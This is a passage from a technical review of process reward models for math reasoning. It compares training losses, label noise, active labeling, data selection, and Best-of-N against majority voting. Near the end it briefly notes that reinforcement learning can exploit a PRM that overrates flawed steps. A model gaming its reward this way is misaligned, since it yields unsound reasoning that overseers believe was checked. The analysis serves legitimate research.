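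On ProcessBench, cross-entropy beat the ranking loss on every part except GSM8K. One possible reason is that a ranking loss controls the gaps between scores more than their level, so a threshold of 0.5 may suit it badly. In an example from Li and Li, a seven-step solution goes wrong at step 4. PQM's scores, converted to probabilities, are 0.42, 0.49 and 0.48 for the first three steps and 0.004 for the fourth. The scores drop at the right step, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag step 1. The cross-entropy PRM's scores decline slowly from 0.92 to 0.40, and the same threshold would flag step 6. Choosing a threshold separately for each loss would make the comparison fairer.

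### Is the gain due to noise tolerance?

The ranking loss can also help when people provide the labels. *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three losses on the human-labelled PRM800K. With a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, ranking reached 84.1% on MATH500 and cross-entropy 82.0%, averaged over pools of 8 to 64 solutions. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranking reached 75.3% and cross-entropy 75.4%. Human labels contain some errors, but not the ones that completers make. The mathematics model's two-point gain on PRM800K is about the same size as the typical gain on *Math-Shepherd*, which suggests that much of the benefit is unrelated to rollout noise.

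Comparing responses should remove errors they share. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study rewards with two parts, one that depends on the candidate response and one shared by every response to the same prompt. Subtracting one candidate's reward from another's cancels the shared part. Suppose two possible next steps should have success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, but a weak completer lowers both by 0.3. The estimates become 0.6 and 0.2, but the difference is still 0.4.

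Random errors don't cancel in this way. If the two estimates have independent errors of the same size, their difference has twice the variance of either one. Lee and colleagues accordingly find that neither approach is always better. In their simulations, predicting each reward directly worked better when there was no shared error, but comparisons became the better choice as the shared error grew. In a test on steps from competition problems, a search guided by a PRM trained on pairs solved 16 of 100 problems, compared with 15 for one trained on success rates. With a slightly larger scoring network, the searches solved 13 and 10, respectively. These differences are too small to show which approach is better.

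PQM gets only part of this benefit. It compares steps within one solution, and it starts from hard labels, which don't record how much success rates differ. It also fixes the starting point at 0, so shifting all the scores changes the loss, but the fixed point is useful because Best-of-N has to compare scores across different solutions. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) found that a margin loss and squared error complemented each other in a model that scores steps, and warns that comparisons alone may leave the model unable to compare steps that follow different beginnings. Pairwise training can also do worse than soft labels, as it did for Luo and colleagues.

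### Has anyone varied the noise rate?

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of wrong step labels while training with a ranking loss. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes cross-entropy as sensitive to noisy labels and cites PQM as an alternative, but doesn't use it as a baseline. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* analyzes step labels flipped at a constant rate, but only for a loss that treats each step separately. Zhang, Gao and colleagues altered the boundaries between steps in ProcessBench, but this tests robustness to messy input, not to wrong training labels.

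The closest experiments use labels for whole responses rather than individual steps. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on pairs of chatbot responses, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in up to half of the pairs. It used the Bradley-Terry loss, in which the difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that one is better. A small model, DeBERTa, still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. But the average score gap between the two responses shrank much sooner, halving when 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

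Like random errors in hard labels, swaps shrink the gap between scores but keep their order if fewer than half of the labels are swapped. If people prefer response A over B 90% of the time, swapping 30% of the labels lowers the best-fitting score difference from 2.20 to 0.66.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gradual decline with graded preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random and to 75.7% when half were. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* also flipped 10% to 40% of preference labels in an artificial task with images of digits.

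These results probably overstate how robust ranking losses would be on rollout labels. A random swap is equally likely to favor either response, so the errors mostly cancel across similar pairs. Rollout errors are systematic, so the labels can consistently rank a sound step below steps that are no better.

PRM800K's human labels would allow a direct test. A team could move the first-error label one or two steps earlier or later in 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the solutions, choosing them at random in one version and mainly from hard problems in another. It could then train PRMs with all three losses, choosing a separate score threshold for each. If the ranking loss's lead grows with the error rate, it tolerates misplaced labels better than the other losses do. If the lead exists with clean labels and stays the same as the error rate rises, the ranking loss is simply a better objective for choosing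 answers.

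## Which solutions are worth an expensive label?

A strong judge's labels are most useful on solutions that the PRM can't yet score with confidence. In a test on 100,000 solutions, an active-labeling method called ActPRM matched the accuracy of full labeling with judge labels for half of them. A PRM trained on the same number of randomly chosen solutions scored 3.3 points lower. But active labeling only selects which solutions to label and doesn't make the labels more accurate. The solutions that a PRM scores with low confidence are often the ones that a judge mislabels, so the method works best when the judge is much stronger than the PRM.

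### How ActPRM selects solutions

Duan and colleagues introduced ActPRM in April 2025. Its PRM, like the one Qiao and colleagues later built, has many scoring heads on one language model, and each head estimates the probability that a step is correct. The step's score is the average of these estimates, and their standard deviation measures how much the heads disagree.

Heads on a shared model can easily become copies of one another. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for uncertainty in reward models, describes the usual remedy. Each head starts from its own random weights, and the loss includes a penalty for moving far from them. Their predictions then agree where the training data determines the answer and tend to differ elsewhere.

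ActPRM uses confidence and spread to measure the PRM's uncertainty about each step. Confidence is the larger of the average p and 1 minus that average, so it is low when the average is near 0.5. A large spread suggests that the PRM was trained on too few similar steps. ActPRM selects a solution for labeling if any step up to the first predicted error has confidence below 0.95 or a spread above 0.005.

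The example below applies the rule to the two wrong ticket solutions from earlier sections. The scores are invented, the PRM has only four heads, and an average below 0.5 counts as a predicted error.

| Solution and step | Scores from four heads | Average | Confidence | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution, step 1 | 0.991, 0.993, 0.990, 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| First solution, step 2 | 0.972, 0.978, 0.969, 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.004 |
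| First solution, step 3 (50 − 10 = 30) | 0.38, 0.46, 0.31, 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.070 |
| Second solution, step 1 | 0.991, 0.993, 0.990, 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| Second solution, step 2 (20% of 40 is 8) | 0.012, 0.016, 0.010, 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 0.003 |

ActPRM selects the first solution because step 3 fails both tests. The judge, QwQ-32B, then labels it, and the PRM trains on that label. ActPRM skips the second solution because the PRM already predicts with high confidence that step 2 is wrong. The later steps don't affect the selection, even if the heads disagree about them. A skipped solution gets no label and isn't used for training. Selection continues during training, so a type of step that had uncertain predictions early on may no longer trigger a label later.

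The spread test can also select a solution that looks safe from the heads' average score. If the heads give a step 0.96, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, its confidence is 0.975, but its spread is 0.013.

ActPRM selects a whole solution if any of its steps is doubtful, so it selects long solutions more often. If each step had an independent 10% chance of being doubtful, ActPRM would select 41% of five-step solutions and 79% of fifteen-step ones. Longer solutions usually take a judge more tokens to check, so if ActPRM selects half of the solutions, labeling only those probably saves less than half of the compute.

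The rule also can't catch an error that every head accepts with high confidence, because ActPRM then doesn't send the solution to the judge.

### What selection adds

Duan and colleagues tested ActPRM on a pool of 100,000 solutions, with QwQ-32B as the judge throughout. With half of the pool labeled, ActPRM reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3, which matched training on the fully labeled pool. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower. With 62.5% of the pool labeled, ActPRM reached 68.0, but its 0.7-point lead over full labeling could be due to chance.

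This is good evidence for selection because every condition uses the same judge. A PRM trained on randomly selected solutions needed another 50,000 labels to gain about three points, which ActPRM gained without the extra labels.

The team's ablations covered the two kinds of uncertainty and the number of heads, and the final rule uses both kinds of uncertainty. Using more heads gives a more precise estimate of how much their scores vary. If the scores vary independently and roughly normally, a spread estimated from four heads is typically off by about 40%, and one estimated from 32 heads by about 13%. A noisy estimate would often fall on the wrong side of a threshold as strict as 0.005.

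Uncertainty was also a good guide to where a judge would help in a related experiment outside mathematics. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model that compares two chatbot responses. The model ranked pairs wrongly more often when it was uncertain. Sending those pairs to a judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs.

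They based the choice only on uncertainty that more data could reduce, which corresponds roughly to ActPRM's spread. When people themselves disagree about which response is better, a judge can add little. That is less of a problem in mathematics, where even a step that the PRM scores at 0.5 is usually either right or wrong. ActPRM therefore has good reason to select on low confidence too.

### The large run and its judge

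For its main result, the team applied ActPRM to 1,061,763 solutions and kept 563,030, or 53%. The PRM trained on these scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's 7B PRM and 81.6 for the judge. A second version, ActPRM-X, started from Qwen's PRM instead of an ordinary mathematics model and scored 76.0.

ActPRM's 1.5-point lead over Qwen's PRM is weak evidence that selecting solutions helped, because ActPRM's judge was also 20 points better than Qwen's. ActPRM-X improved on its starting model by 2.5 points, but it benefited from Qwen's training data as well as the new labels, so it isn't a cheaper alternative to consensus filtering.

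The PRM still scores 6.6 points below its judge, and more labels of the same kind may close only part of that gap. The large run used about eleven times as many labels as the half-budget test and scored 7.7 points higher, although the two runs drew on different pools.

### Where the 6% figure comes from

Duan and colleagues put ActPRM's labeling cost at 6% of Qwen's. The comparison depends on their own estimate of how many tokens Qwen generated, most of them in rollouts.

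Selection accounts for only a small part of this saving. ActPRM labeled 53% of its pool, so labeling all of it with QwQ-32B would have taken about 11% of Qwen's estimated total, assuming that selected and skipped solutions take equally long to judge. Doing without rollouts therefore reduced the total by a factor of about nine, and selection roughly halved what remained.

Counting tokens also ignores the size of the model that generates them. Compute per token is roughly proportional to model size, and Qwen's completers had either 7 or 72 billion parameters. Measured in compute, ActPRM's 6% would be about 27% if the smaller completer had generated all of Qwen's tokens, and less than 3% if the larger one had. The real figure is probably between the two, so the saving is large, but 6% is too precise.

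### When uncertain solutions get the worst labels

Active labeling assumes the labeler is right about the examples it receives. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) points out that examples that are uncertain for a model are also likely to be uncertain for whoever labels them. In the paper's model of label noise, the chance of a wrong label is higher when the labeler is less accurate or the classifier is more uncertain.

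Suppose a PRM is uncertain about 30% of the solutions in a pool, and the judge mislabels 30% of those but only 5% of the rest. If solutions were selected at random, 12.5% of the labels would be wrong, compared with 30% if only uncertain solutions were selected. ActPRM faces a version of this problem, since QwQ-32B does worse on the harder parts of ProcessBench, where a 7B PRM is also likely to be unsure.

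In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) used three small datasets, on breast tumors, banknotes and gamma-ray signals, to test whether the extra errors cancel the benefit. Uy started a simple classifier with 20 correct labels and added 100 more, either for random examples or for those closest to the classifier's decision boundary. On average, up to 30% of the new labels were wrong. Errors were either equally likely for every label or more likely for difficult examples. Uy repeated each comparison 100 times.

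With correct labels, choosing uncertain examples improved average accuracy over the labeling run by 1.1 to 1.8 points. On the tumor data, at average error rates from 2.5% to 20%, concentrating label errors on difficult examples reduced this advantage by about one point more than spreading them evenly. The other two datasets showed no such effect. Across all three, the average advantage of choosing uncertain examples never fell below zero.

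Uy also tested whether errors on difficult examples do more damage than errors elsewhere. The control spread errors evenly but gave the classifier the same average share of wrong labels by the end. Errors on difficult examples did no more harm than evenly spread ones, and on the gamma-ray data they did less harm at two error rates. The main danger therefore seems to be the number of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling collects, which better labeling can reduce.

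These results are mildly reassuring for ActPRM, but the errors in the experiment were easier to overcome than a judge's would be. The experiment flipped labels independently, so nearby correct labels could outweigh a wrong one. A judge that gets a theorem wrong will mislabel every solution that uses it, and active labeling may keep selecting those solutions because the PRM is uncertain about them.

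On the gamma-ray data with correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy at the classifier's usual threshold by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, which measures how well the scores rank examples, by 2.2 points. ProcessBench depends on a threshold and Best-of-N depends on ranking, so active labeling that improves ProcessBench results may not improve Best-of-N answer selection.

One remedy is to spend more on each difficult label. Ahadi and colleagues choose which examples to label, and which labeler gets each one, to limit the expected noise. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, look for regions of the data whose chosen example seems to have a wrong label, then sample from those regions again. This improved standard active-learning methods on several image benchmarks. For step labels, a simple version would run the judge twice on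 every selected solution and keep the solutions where both runs give the same first-error location. If ActPRM selects half of the pool, this takes about as many judge calls as labeling the whole pool once.

### Choosing among rollout labels that already exist

A similar selection problem arises after labeling, when a team has more rollout labels than it needs. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (February 2026) studied VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which has 565,096 solutions to problems with images and 3.17 million steps, each with 16 rollouts. With the usual hard labels, only 3.6% of the steps count as wrong, and 7.7% of the solutions contain both correct and wrong steps.

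The paper argues that steps marked correct after very few successes act like flipped labels. It estimates the risk by treating a step's true success rate as unknown and updating the estimate with the number of successes observed. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, and a step counts as unreliable when its true rate is below 20%, then a step with one success in 16 has an 88% probability of being unreliable. That probability falls to 24% with four successes and to under 1% with eight.

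Marking steps with few successes as wrong doesn't help. Requiring at least two successes for a label of 1 lowered F1 slightly, and requiring three lowered it by two to three points, in line with Qwen's results for stricter thresholds. Leaving these doubtful steps out avoids having to label them right or wrong.

The selection rule, called the Balanced-Information Score, is

score = [m(1 − m) + 0.05] × R,

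where m is the share of the solution's steps labeled 1, and R is the average rollout estimate of those steps. If no step is labeled 1, R is set to 1. The first factor is largest when half of the steps are marked wrong, and the second favors correct labels with many successes behind them. The constant 0.05 keeps solutions with only one kind of label from scoring zero. The method ranks the solutions within each of the 38 source datasets and keeps the same top fraction of each.

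| Solution | m | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket solution | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Same labels, but one success in 16 for each step labeled 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Fully correct, and every rollout succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The first ticket solution gets a high score even though its third step is mislabeled as correct. R averages over the solution, so the two sound steps outweigh the doubtful one. The score can be used to filter out solutions whose positive labels are mostly weak, but not to find individual errors.

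The team trained PRMs from two vision-language models and tested them on VisualProcessBench. The table gives F1 over all steps.

| Share of solutions kept | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, selected | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 15% | 63.3 | 65.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
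| 35% | 63.5 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

Selection beat random choice in all twelve comparisons. It matched training on the full dataset with 10% of the solutions for InternVL and 25% for Qwen. The size of any single gain is less certain. The Qwen PRM trained on a random 15% scored two points lower than the one trained on a random 10%, which suggests chance can move a result by a couple of points.

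Most of the gain seems to come from showing the PRM more errors, not from avoiding wrong labels. With a quarter of the data and the InternVL model, a random subset scored 63.4. Favoring solutions with both kinds of label, without considering R, raised this to 64.7, and the full rule reached 65.5. Ranking by R alone gave only 62.8. Even the quarter with the lowest success rates, which has the weakest positive labels, scored 64.2. It probably beat the random subset because 12.6% of its steps were marked wrong, compared with 3.6% in the random subset.

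The PRMs were also useful for choosing answers. Best-of-16 accuracy, averaged over four problem sets, was 38.4% with the selected quarter of the data, 37.1% with a random quarter and 37.0% with all the data. A random quarter therefore worked about as well as the full data, and selection added 1.3 points.

In the same experiments, soft labels scored more than three points below hard labels on the full dataset with both models. The PRMs appear to have been trained with cross-entropy on both label types, so this result is an exception to the earlier pattern in which soft labels did better whenever a study trained on them with cross-entropy. It fits the other pattern, that soft labels help more with choosing answers than with judging steps.

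Unlike ActPRM, this method saves only training compute. The score is computed from the success counts, so someone must first run all 16 rollouts from every step, or about 51 million in total. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), which introduced BetaPRM, trains on the same data but keeps weak labels and uses the number of successes out of 16 in its loss.

### Choosing solutions by the entropy of their text

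A third approach selects solutions before any steps are labeled, using the probabilities the language model gave its own words. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, had three language models write 32 solutions to each of 3,500 MATH problems. For every problem and model, they kept the two most uncertain solutions with right answers and the six most uncertain with wrong ones.

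They also used uncertainty to decide where to run rollouts. In each solution with a wrong answer, they started at the step where uncertainty rose most from the step before. If rollouts from that step did worse than rollouts from the question alone, they marked that step and every later step as wrong. Otherwise, they tried the step with the next-largest rise. They marked every step of a solution with a right answer as correct.

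The team trained a 7B PRM on the resulting 40,000 examples and compared it with PRMs trained on three other sets of the same size.

| How the solutions were chosen | How the error was located | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty | Rise in uncertainty, checked by rollouts | 40.3 |
| Highest uncertainty | First error, found by binary search | 40.7 |
| Lowest similarity to one another | Rise in uncertainty, checked by rollouts | 36.7 |
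| Highest uncertainty | Random step | 23.5 |

Choosing uncertain solutions was 3.6 points better than choosing dissimilar ones. None of the four sets used randomly chosen solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much better selection is than random choice. The search for errors has clearer support. It gave nearly the same F1 as binary search and generated 40% fewer tokens on a sample of 1,500 solutions.

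The search usually stopped after testing one or two steps, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that uncertainty locates errors well. But rollouts tend to fail from any step after an error, so a step that comes too late can also pass the check. If a solution goes wrong at step 2 of 8, seven of its steps would probably pass, and the search would then often mark flawed steps as correct.

The measure of uncertainty is also questionable. The published formula rescales the probabilities of a solution's tokens so that they sum to 1, then takes the entropy of the result. Four tokens that each had probability 1 get an entropy of 1.39. If one of them had probability 0.1 instead, the entropy would fall to 1.21, even though the model was less certain. Entropy also grows with the number of tokens, from 4.6 for 100 equally likely tokens to 5.3 for 200. If the team's code follows this formula, the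 method may mainly have selected long solutions, which have more places for errors.

Like SCAN, this method never checks solutions with right answers for flawed steps. A more accurate measure of the language model's uncertainty would therefore lead it to add more flawed steps to the training set with the label "correct".

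## Do cleaner step labels help when the reward model is used?

Cleaner step labels help a PRM choose answers, but much less than they help it find errors. Denoising the labels raised Best-of-8 accuracy by 1.3 points in one comparison and 4.4 in another. The finished PRMs beat majority voting, which needs no training, by only 0.1 to 1.4 points in their main tests. Best-of-8 is a weak test of step labels, because a model that rarely locates errors can do well on it.

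### The reversal in Qwen's data

Zhang and colleagues used their PRMs to choose among eight solutions to each problem, all generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The PRMs trained on Qwen's rollout labels, judge labels and human labels ranked in the opposite order on this test from their order on ProcessBench.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's rollouts | 65.9 | 40.1 |
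| Judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Public *Math-Shepherd* rollouts | 64.3 | 28.9 |

All four scored below majority voting, at 66.2%. The *Math-Shepherd* row breaks the pattern, since that PRM came last on both tests.

The reversal also rests on small differences. More than two-thirds of the one-point gap between rollout and human labels comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions, where the scores were 41.9% and 37.1%, a difference of 13 questions. On the other six sets, the average gap is 0.4 points. The data support the claim that the label source barely affected Best-of-8 scores, but not the stronger claim that worse labels improve answer selection.

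### Right answers reached by flawed steps

A PRM can score higher on best-of-8 by accepting bad reasoning. Suppose a solution to the ticket problem treats the two price changes as canceling because 25% of 40 and 20% of 40 are both 10. The second figure is wrong, but the price does return to 40. Three tickets then cost 120 euros, and the solution gets the right answer, 80 euros in change from 200. If the other seven solutions all have wrong answers, a PRM that misses the error can pass the problem by picking this solution, while a PRM that catches it will probably pick one of the others and fail.

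Catching the error does no harm if at least one of the eight solutions is sound throughout. The harm should therefore be greatest on hard problems, where sound solutions are rare and flawed ones with right answers are common.

PRMs differ widely in how often they detect such flaws, but these differences have little effect on Best-of-8 accuracy. Qwen's released 7B PRM detects 53.9% of them, while the same base model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels detects 3.8%. Their Best-of-8 scores were much closer, at 67.6% and 64.3%. Human labels raised detection from 3.8% to 38.2% but Best-of-8 accuracy by only 0.6 points.

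This explanation doesn't fully account for the reversal. If catching these flaws were the main reason human labels did worse, the loss should be large on OlympiadBench. But there the PRM trained on human labels slightly beat the one trained on Qwen's rollouts, 44.0% to 43.6%.

### The last step and the scoring rule

A solution's last step usually states its answer. Nothing is left to solve at that point, so a label based on rollouts mostly records whether the answer is right. A PRM trained on these labels can learn to recognize right answers at the last step even if its scores for earlier steps are inaccurate.

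Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in four public PRMs, including the original one from *Math-Shepherd*. The lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions, a much larger proportion than for Qwen's released PRMs. They conclude that the public PRMs had drifted from checking reasoning to checking answers. That is plausible, but any model that predicts success should give its lowest scores near the end of a wrong solution, when recovery is unlikely.

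If the last step carries most of the information, Best-of-N should use only that step's score. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for PRMs trained on rollouts, but their detailed results are mixed. The table shows average Best-of-8 accuracy under three rules for scoring a solution.

| PRM | Labels | Last step | Product | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base model, *Math-Shepherd* data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
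| Original *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen base model, PRM800K data | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen's released 7B PRM | Rollouts and judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

Only the first of the three rollout-trained PRMs did best with the last step's score. SCAN-Pro is another exception in Ding and colleagues' results, scoring 70.1% with the lowest step score and 68.9% with the last. For the PRM trained on human labels, switching from the product of step scores to the lowest added 0.7 points, most of the gap in the original reversal.

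*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* includes two solutions that show how the rule can hide or expose label noise. One correctly subtracts two numbers in base 3. The other treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime and gets a wrong answer. The scores below are out of 100.

| PRM and solution | Average step | Lowest step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rollout labels, correct solution | 75 | 40 | 91 |
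| Raw rollout labels, wrong solution | 82 | 59 | 59 |
| NAIT, correct solution | 92 | 89 | 95 |
| NAIT, wrong solution | 59 | 27 | 27 |

The PRM trained on raw labels gave a valid conversion step a score of 40, which lowers the correct solution's average. This PRM scores the wrong solution higher under the first two rules but not under the last-step rule. Best-of-N would never compare these two solutions, because they answer different problems, but the same misranking can happen among candidate solutions to a single problem. Cleaner labels for middle steps matter only if the rule uses those steps' scores.

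### Gains over majority voting

The three teams used different problems, so the scores in this table are comparable only within a row.

| PRM | Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | PRM | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's 7B PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2 | 67.6 | 74.7 |
| SCAN-Pro | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 68.7 | 70.1 | 75.7 |
| NAIT | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 75.8 | 75.9 | 81.8 |

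Qwen's PRM achieved about 16% of the possible improvement over voting, compared with 20% for SCAN-Pro and 2% for NAIT. Qwen's result is the most consistent, because its PRM beat voting on all seven sets. Most of SCAN-Pro's gain comes from OlympiadBench, where it scored 47.7%, compared with 43.0% for voting.

Ding and colleagues scored Qwen's 7B PRM and SCAN-Pro on the same solutions, and both reached 70.1%, although Qwen's PRM leads by 14 points on ProcessBench. They attribute this to the kind of information in the labels. Rollouts measure whether a solution is heading for the right answer, which is what Best-of-N tests, while a judge identifies where the reasoning fails.

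The gap between error detection and selection was even larger on solutions from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Voting scored 53.2%, Qwen's 7B PRM 55.4% and SCAN-Pro 57.2%. EurusPRM-Stage2 reached 57.4%, although its ProcessBench score of 31.3 is less than half of Qwen's 73.5. It derives its step scores from a model trained only on whether whole solutions are right.

Results from Qwen's own outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole solution, support the same conclusion. This 72B model scored 68.9% on Best-of-8, close to the 72B PRM's 69.3%, but it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, compared with the PRM's 78.3. A developer who only needs to choose among finished answers may not need step labels.

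The advantage over voting also depends on which model writes the solutions. On solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, Qwen's 7B PRM scored 69.9% and voting scored 70.2%. The whole deficit comes from the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, where the PRM trailed by 8.5 points. It led by an average of one point on the other six sets. With 64 solutions per problem from the 7B model, the PRM scored 56.1% and voting scored 56.3%. That deficit comes from four problems in a set of 40, and the PRM led by 3.6 points on the much larger MATH500. These near-ties don't show that the PRM stops helping on mathematics when a stronger model writes the solutions or when there are more solutions to choose from.

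Step scores should matter more in a search, where the PRM has to score unfinished solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model proposed eight candidates for each next step, and the PRM kept the one it scored highest. The 7B PRM reached 63.5%, one point above majority voting over eight full solutions. The 72B PRM reached 66.6%, but the 72B outcome model did about as well by choosing among eight finished solutions (66.5%). They note that the step that looks best may not lead to the right answer, and suggest letting the search backtrack.

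### How much comes from cleaner labels?

The most direct comparison is again between SCAN with and without denoising, with QwQ-32B as the judge both times. Ding and colleagues found that denoising raised Best-of-8 accuracy by 1.3 points, from 69.0% to 70.3%, far less than the 8.3 points it added on ProcessBench.

NAIT's gain was larger because its baseline was poor. On solutions from the 14B model, the PRM trained on raw labels scored 71.5%, below the 72.7% that the model achieved with a single attempt. The judge's filter raised the PRM's score to 74.7%, and the PRM's own revisions raised it to 75.9%, roughly matching voting. The team repeated the test on solutions from three other models.

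| Model that wrote the solutions | One attempt | Majority voting | Raw-label PRM | NAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.8 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 72.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.9 | 75.1 | 69.7 | 76.5 |

NAIT beat the raw-label PRM by 4.8 points on average but beat voting by only 0.4. With the 32B writer, a single attempt beat every method of choosing among eight solutions. The single attempt used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, while the eight solutions were sampled randomly. The sampling settings may have made those eight solutions worse.

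The team scored solutions by their average step score, which may have put the raw-label PRM at a disadvantage. If its last-step scores were more reliable, as in the example above, a different scoring rule might have recovered some of the gain without changing the labels. Li and Li's results with PQM also showed that the choice of loss can affect selection accuracy even with the same labels.

### Agreement among different models

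Agreement between independent solutions can also be used to select answers directly, without a PRM. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. A panel of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem once each without seeing those solutions, and the panel's most common answer was used to choose among the 12 solutions.

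| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 12 solutions | 95.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen's 7B PRM | 92.8 | 29.3 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 94.6 | 32.3 |
| Best other reward model tested | 95.6 | 30.3 |
| Panel of four models | 96.6 | 35.9 |
| Upper limit | 98.6 | 53.0 |

Both Qwen PRMs did worse than a simple vote, even on mathematics. They date from January 2025 and were trained on solutions from much weaker models, so this is a harsh test. A PRM trained on recent solutions might do better.

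The panel had more information than the PRMs because it included answers from three other strong models, and it used far more compute than scoring with a 7B PRM. But extra sampling alone doesn't explain its success. Four answers from four models were right on 70.0% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while a vote over 32 answers from one model was right on 43.3%. Panels of different models also beat repeated samples from one model when Liu matched them for size and average accuracy.

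The reason is that different models' errors overlap less, which is also why a weak and a strong completer make a good pair for labeling. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. Even 0.47 is high, but models can fail on the same problem without giving the same wrong answer.

Liu's formula separates these two effects. The chance that the whole panel agrees on a wrong answer is

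shared error = (chance that all M models are wrong) × s^M,

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most common wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Under Liu's model of problem difficulty, all four are wrong on 19% of problems, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. But if s is 0.5, they all give the same wrong answer on only 1.2% of problems.

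The measured rate was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where multiple-choice options leave fewer ways to be wrong. The panel also can't assign credit to individual steps, so it replaces a PRM for choosing answers but not for guiding a search. Liu adds that a vote may not beat the panel's best member if the others are much weaker.

### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

Label noise probably does more damage in reinforcement learning than in Best-of-8. In Best-of-8, a poor PRM affects only which of eight existing solutions is selected, whereas reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce more of whatever the PRM scores highly. If the PRM consistently scores one kind of flawed step too highly, that kind of step can become more common. Ding and colleagues warn that PRMs remain vulnerable to such exploitation.

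Zhang and colleagues left using their PRMs in reinforcement learning to later work, and the NAIT team lacked the compute to test this use. *ScalePRM* used voted labels to build a PRM, and training a language model with that PRM worked better than training it with known answers. However, the paper did not compare voted labels with labels from single checks.

In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) reward intermediate progress without training a PRM. They collected correct solutions to each problem from several models and used GPT-5.2 to extract the recurring intermediate results, which they call consensus nodes. The training set has 3,870 problems, with an average of 7.6 nodes each. During reinforcement learning, a text-matching rule computes the share of nodes that appear in each new solution.

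For the ticket problem, the nodes might be a price of 50 after the rise, a price of 40 after the fall, and a total of 120 for three tickets. The first ticket solution from earlier sections reaches only the 50, so its node score is 1/3. Yan and colleagues tried three ways of using this score:

- averaging it with the answer score, which gives 0.17 here;
- taking the higher of the two scores, which gives 0.33;
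- rewarding only nodes in the first pass through the data and only final answers afterwards.

The third method worked best overall. Compared with rewarding only final answers, it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 58.4% to 66.6% for a 4B model and from 70.6% to 77.6% for an 8B model when used with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DAPO. The results were less stable with another algorithm, GRPO, where the method lowered the 4B model's GSM8K accuracy from 92.1% to 83.0%.

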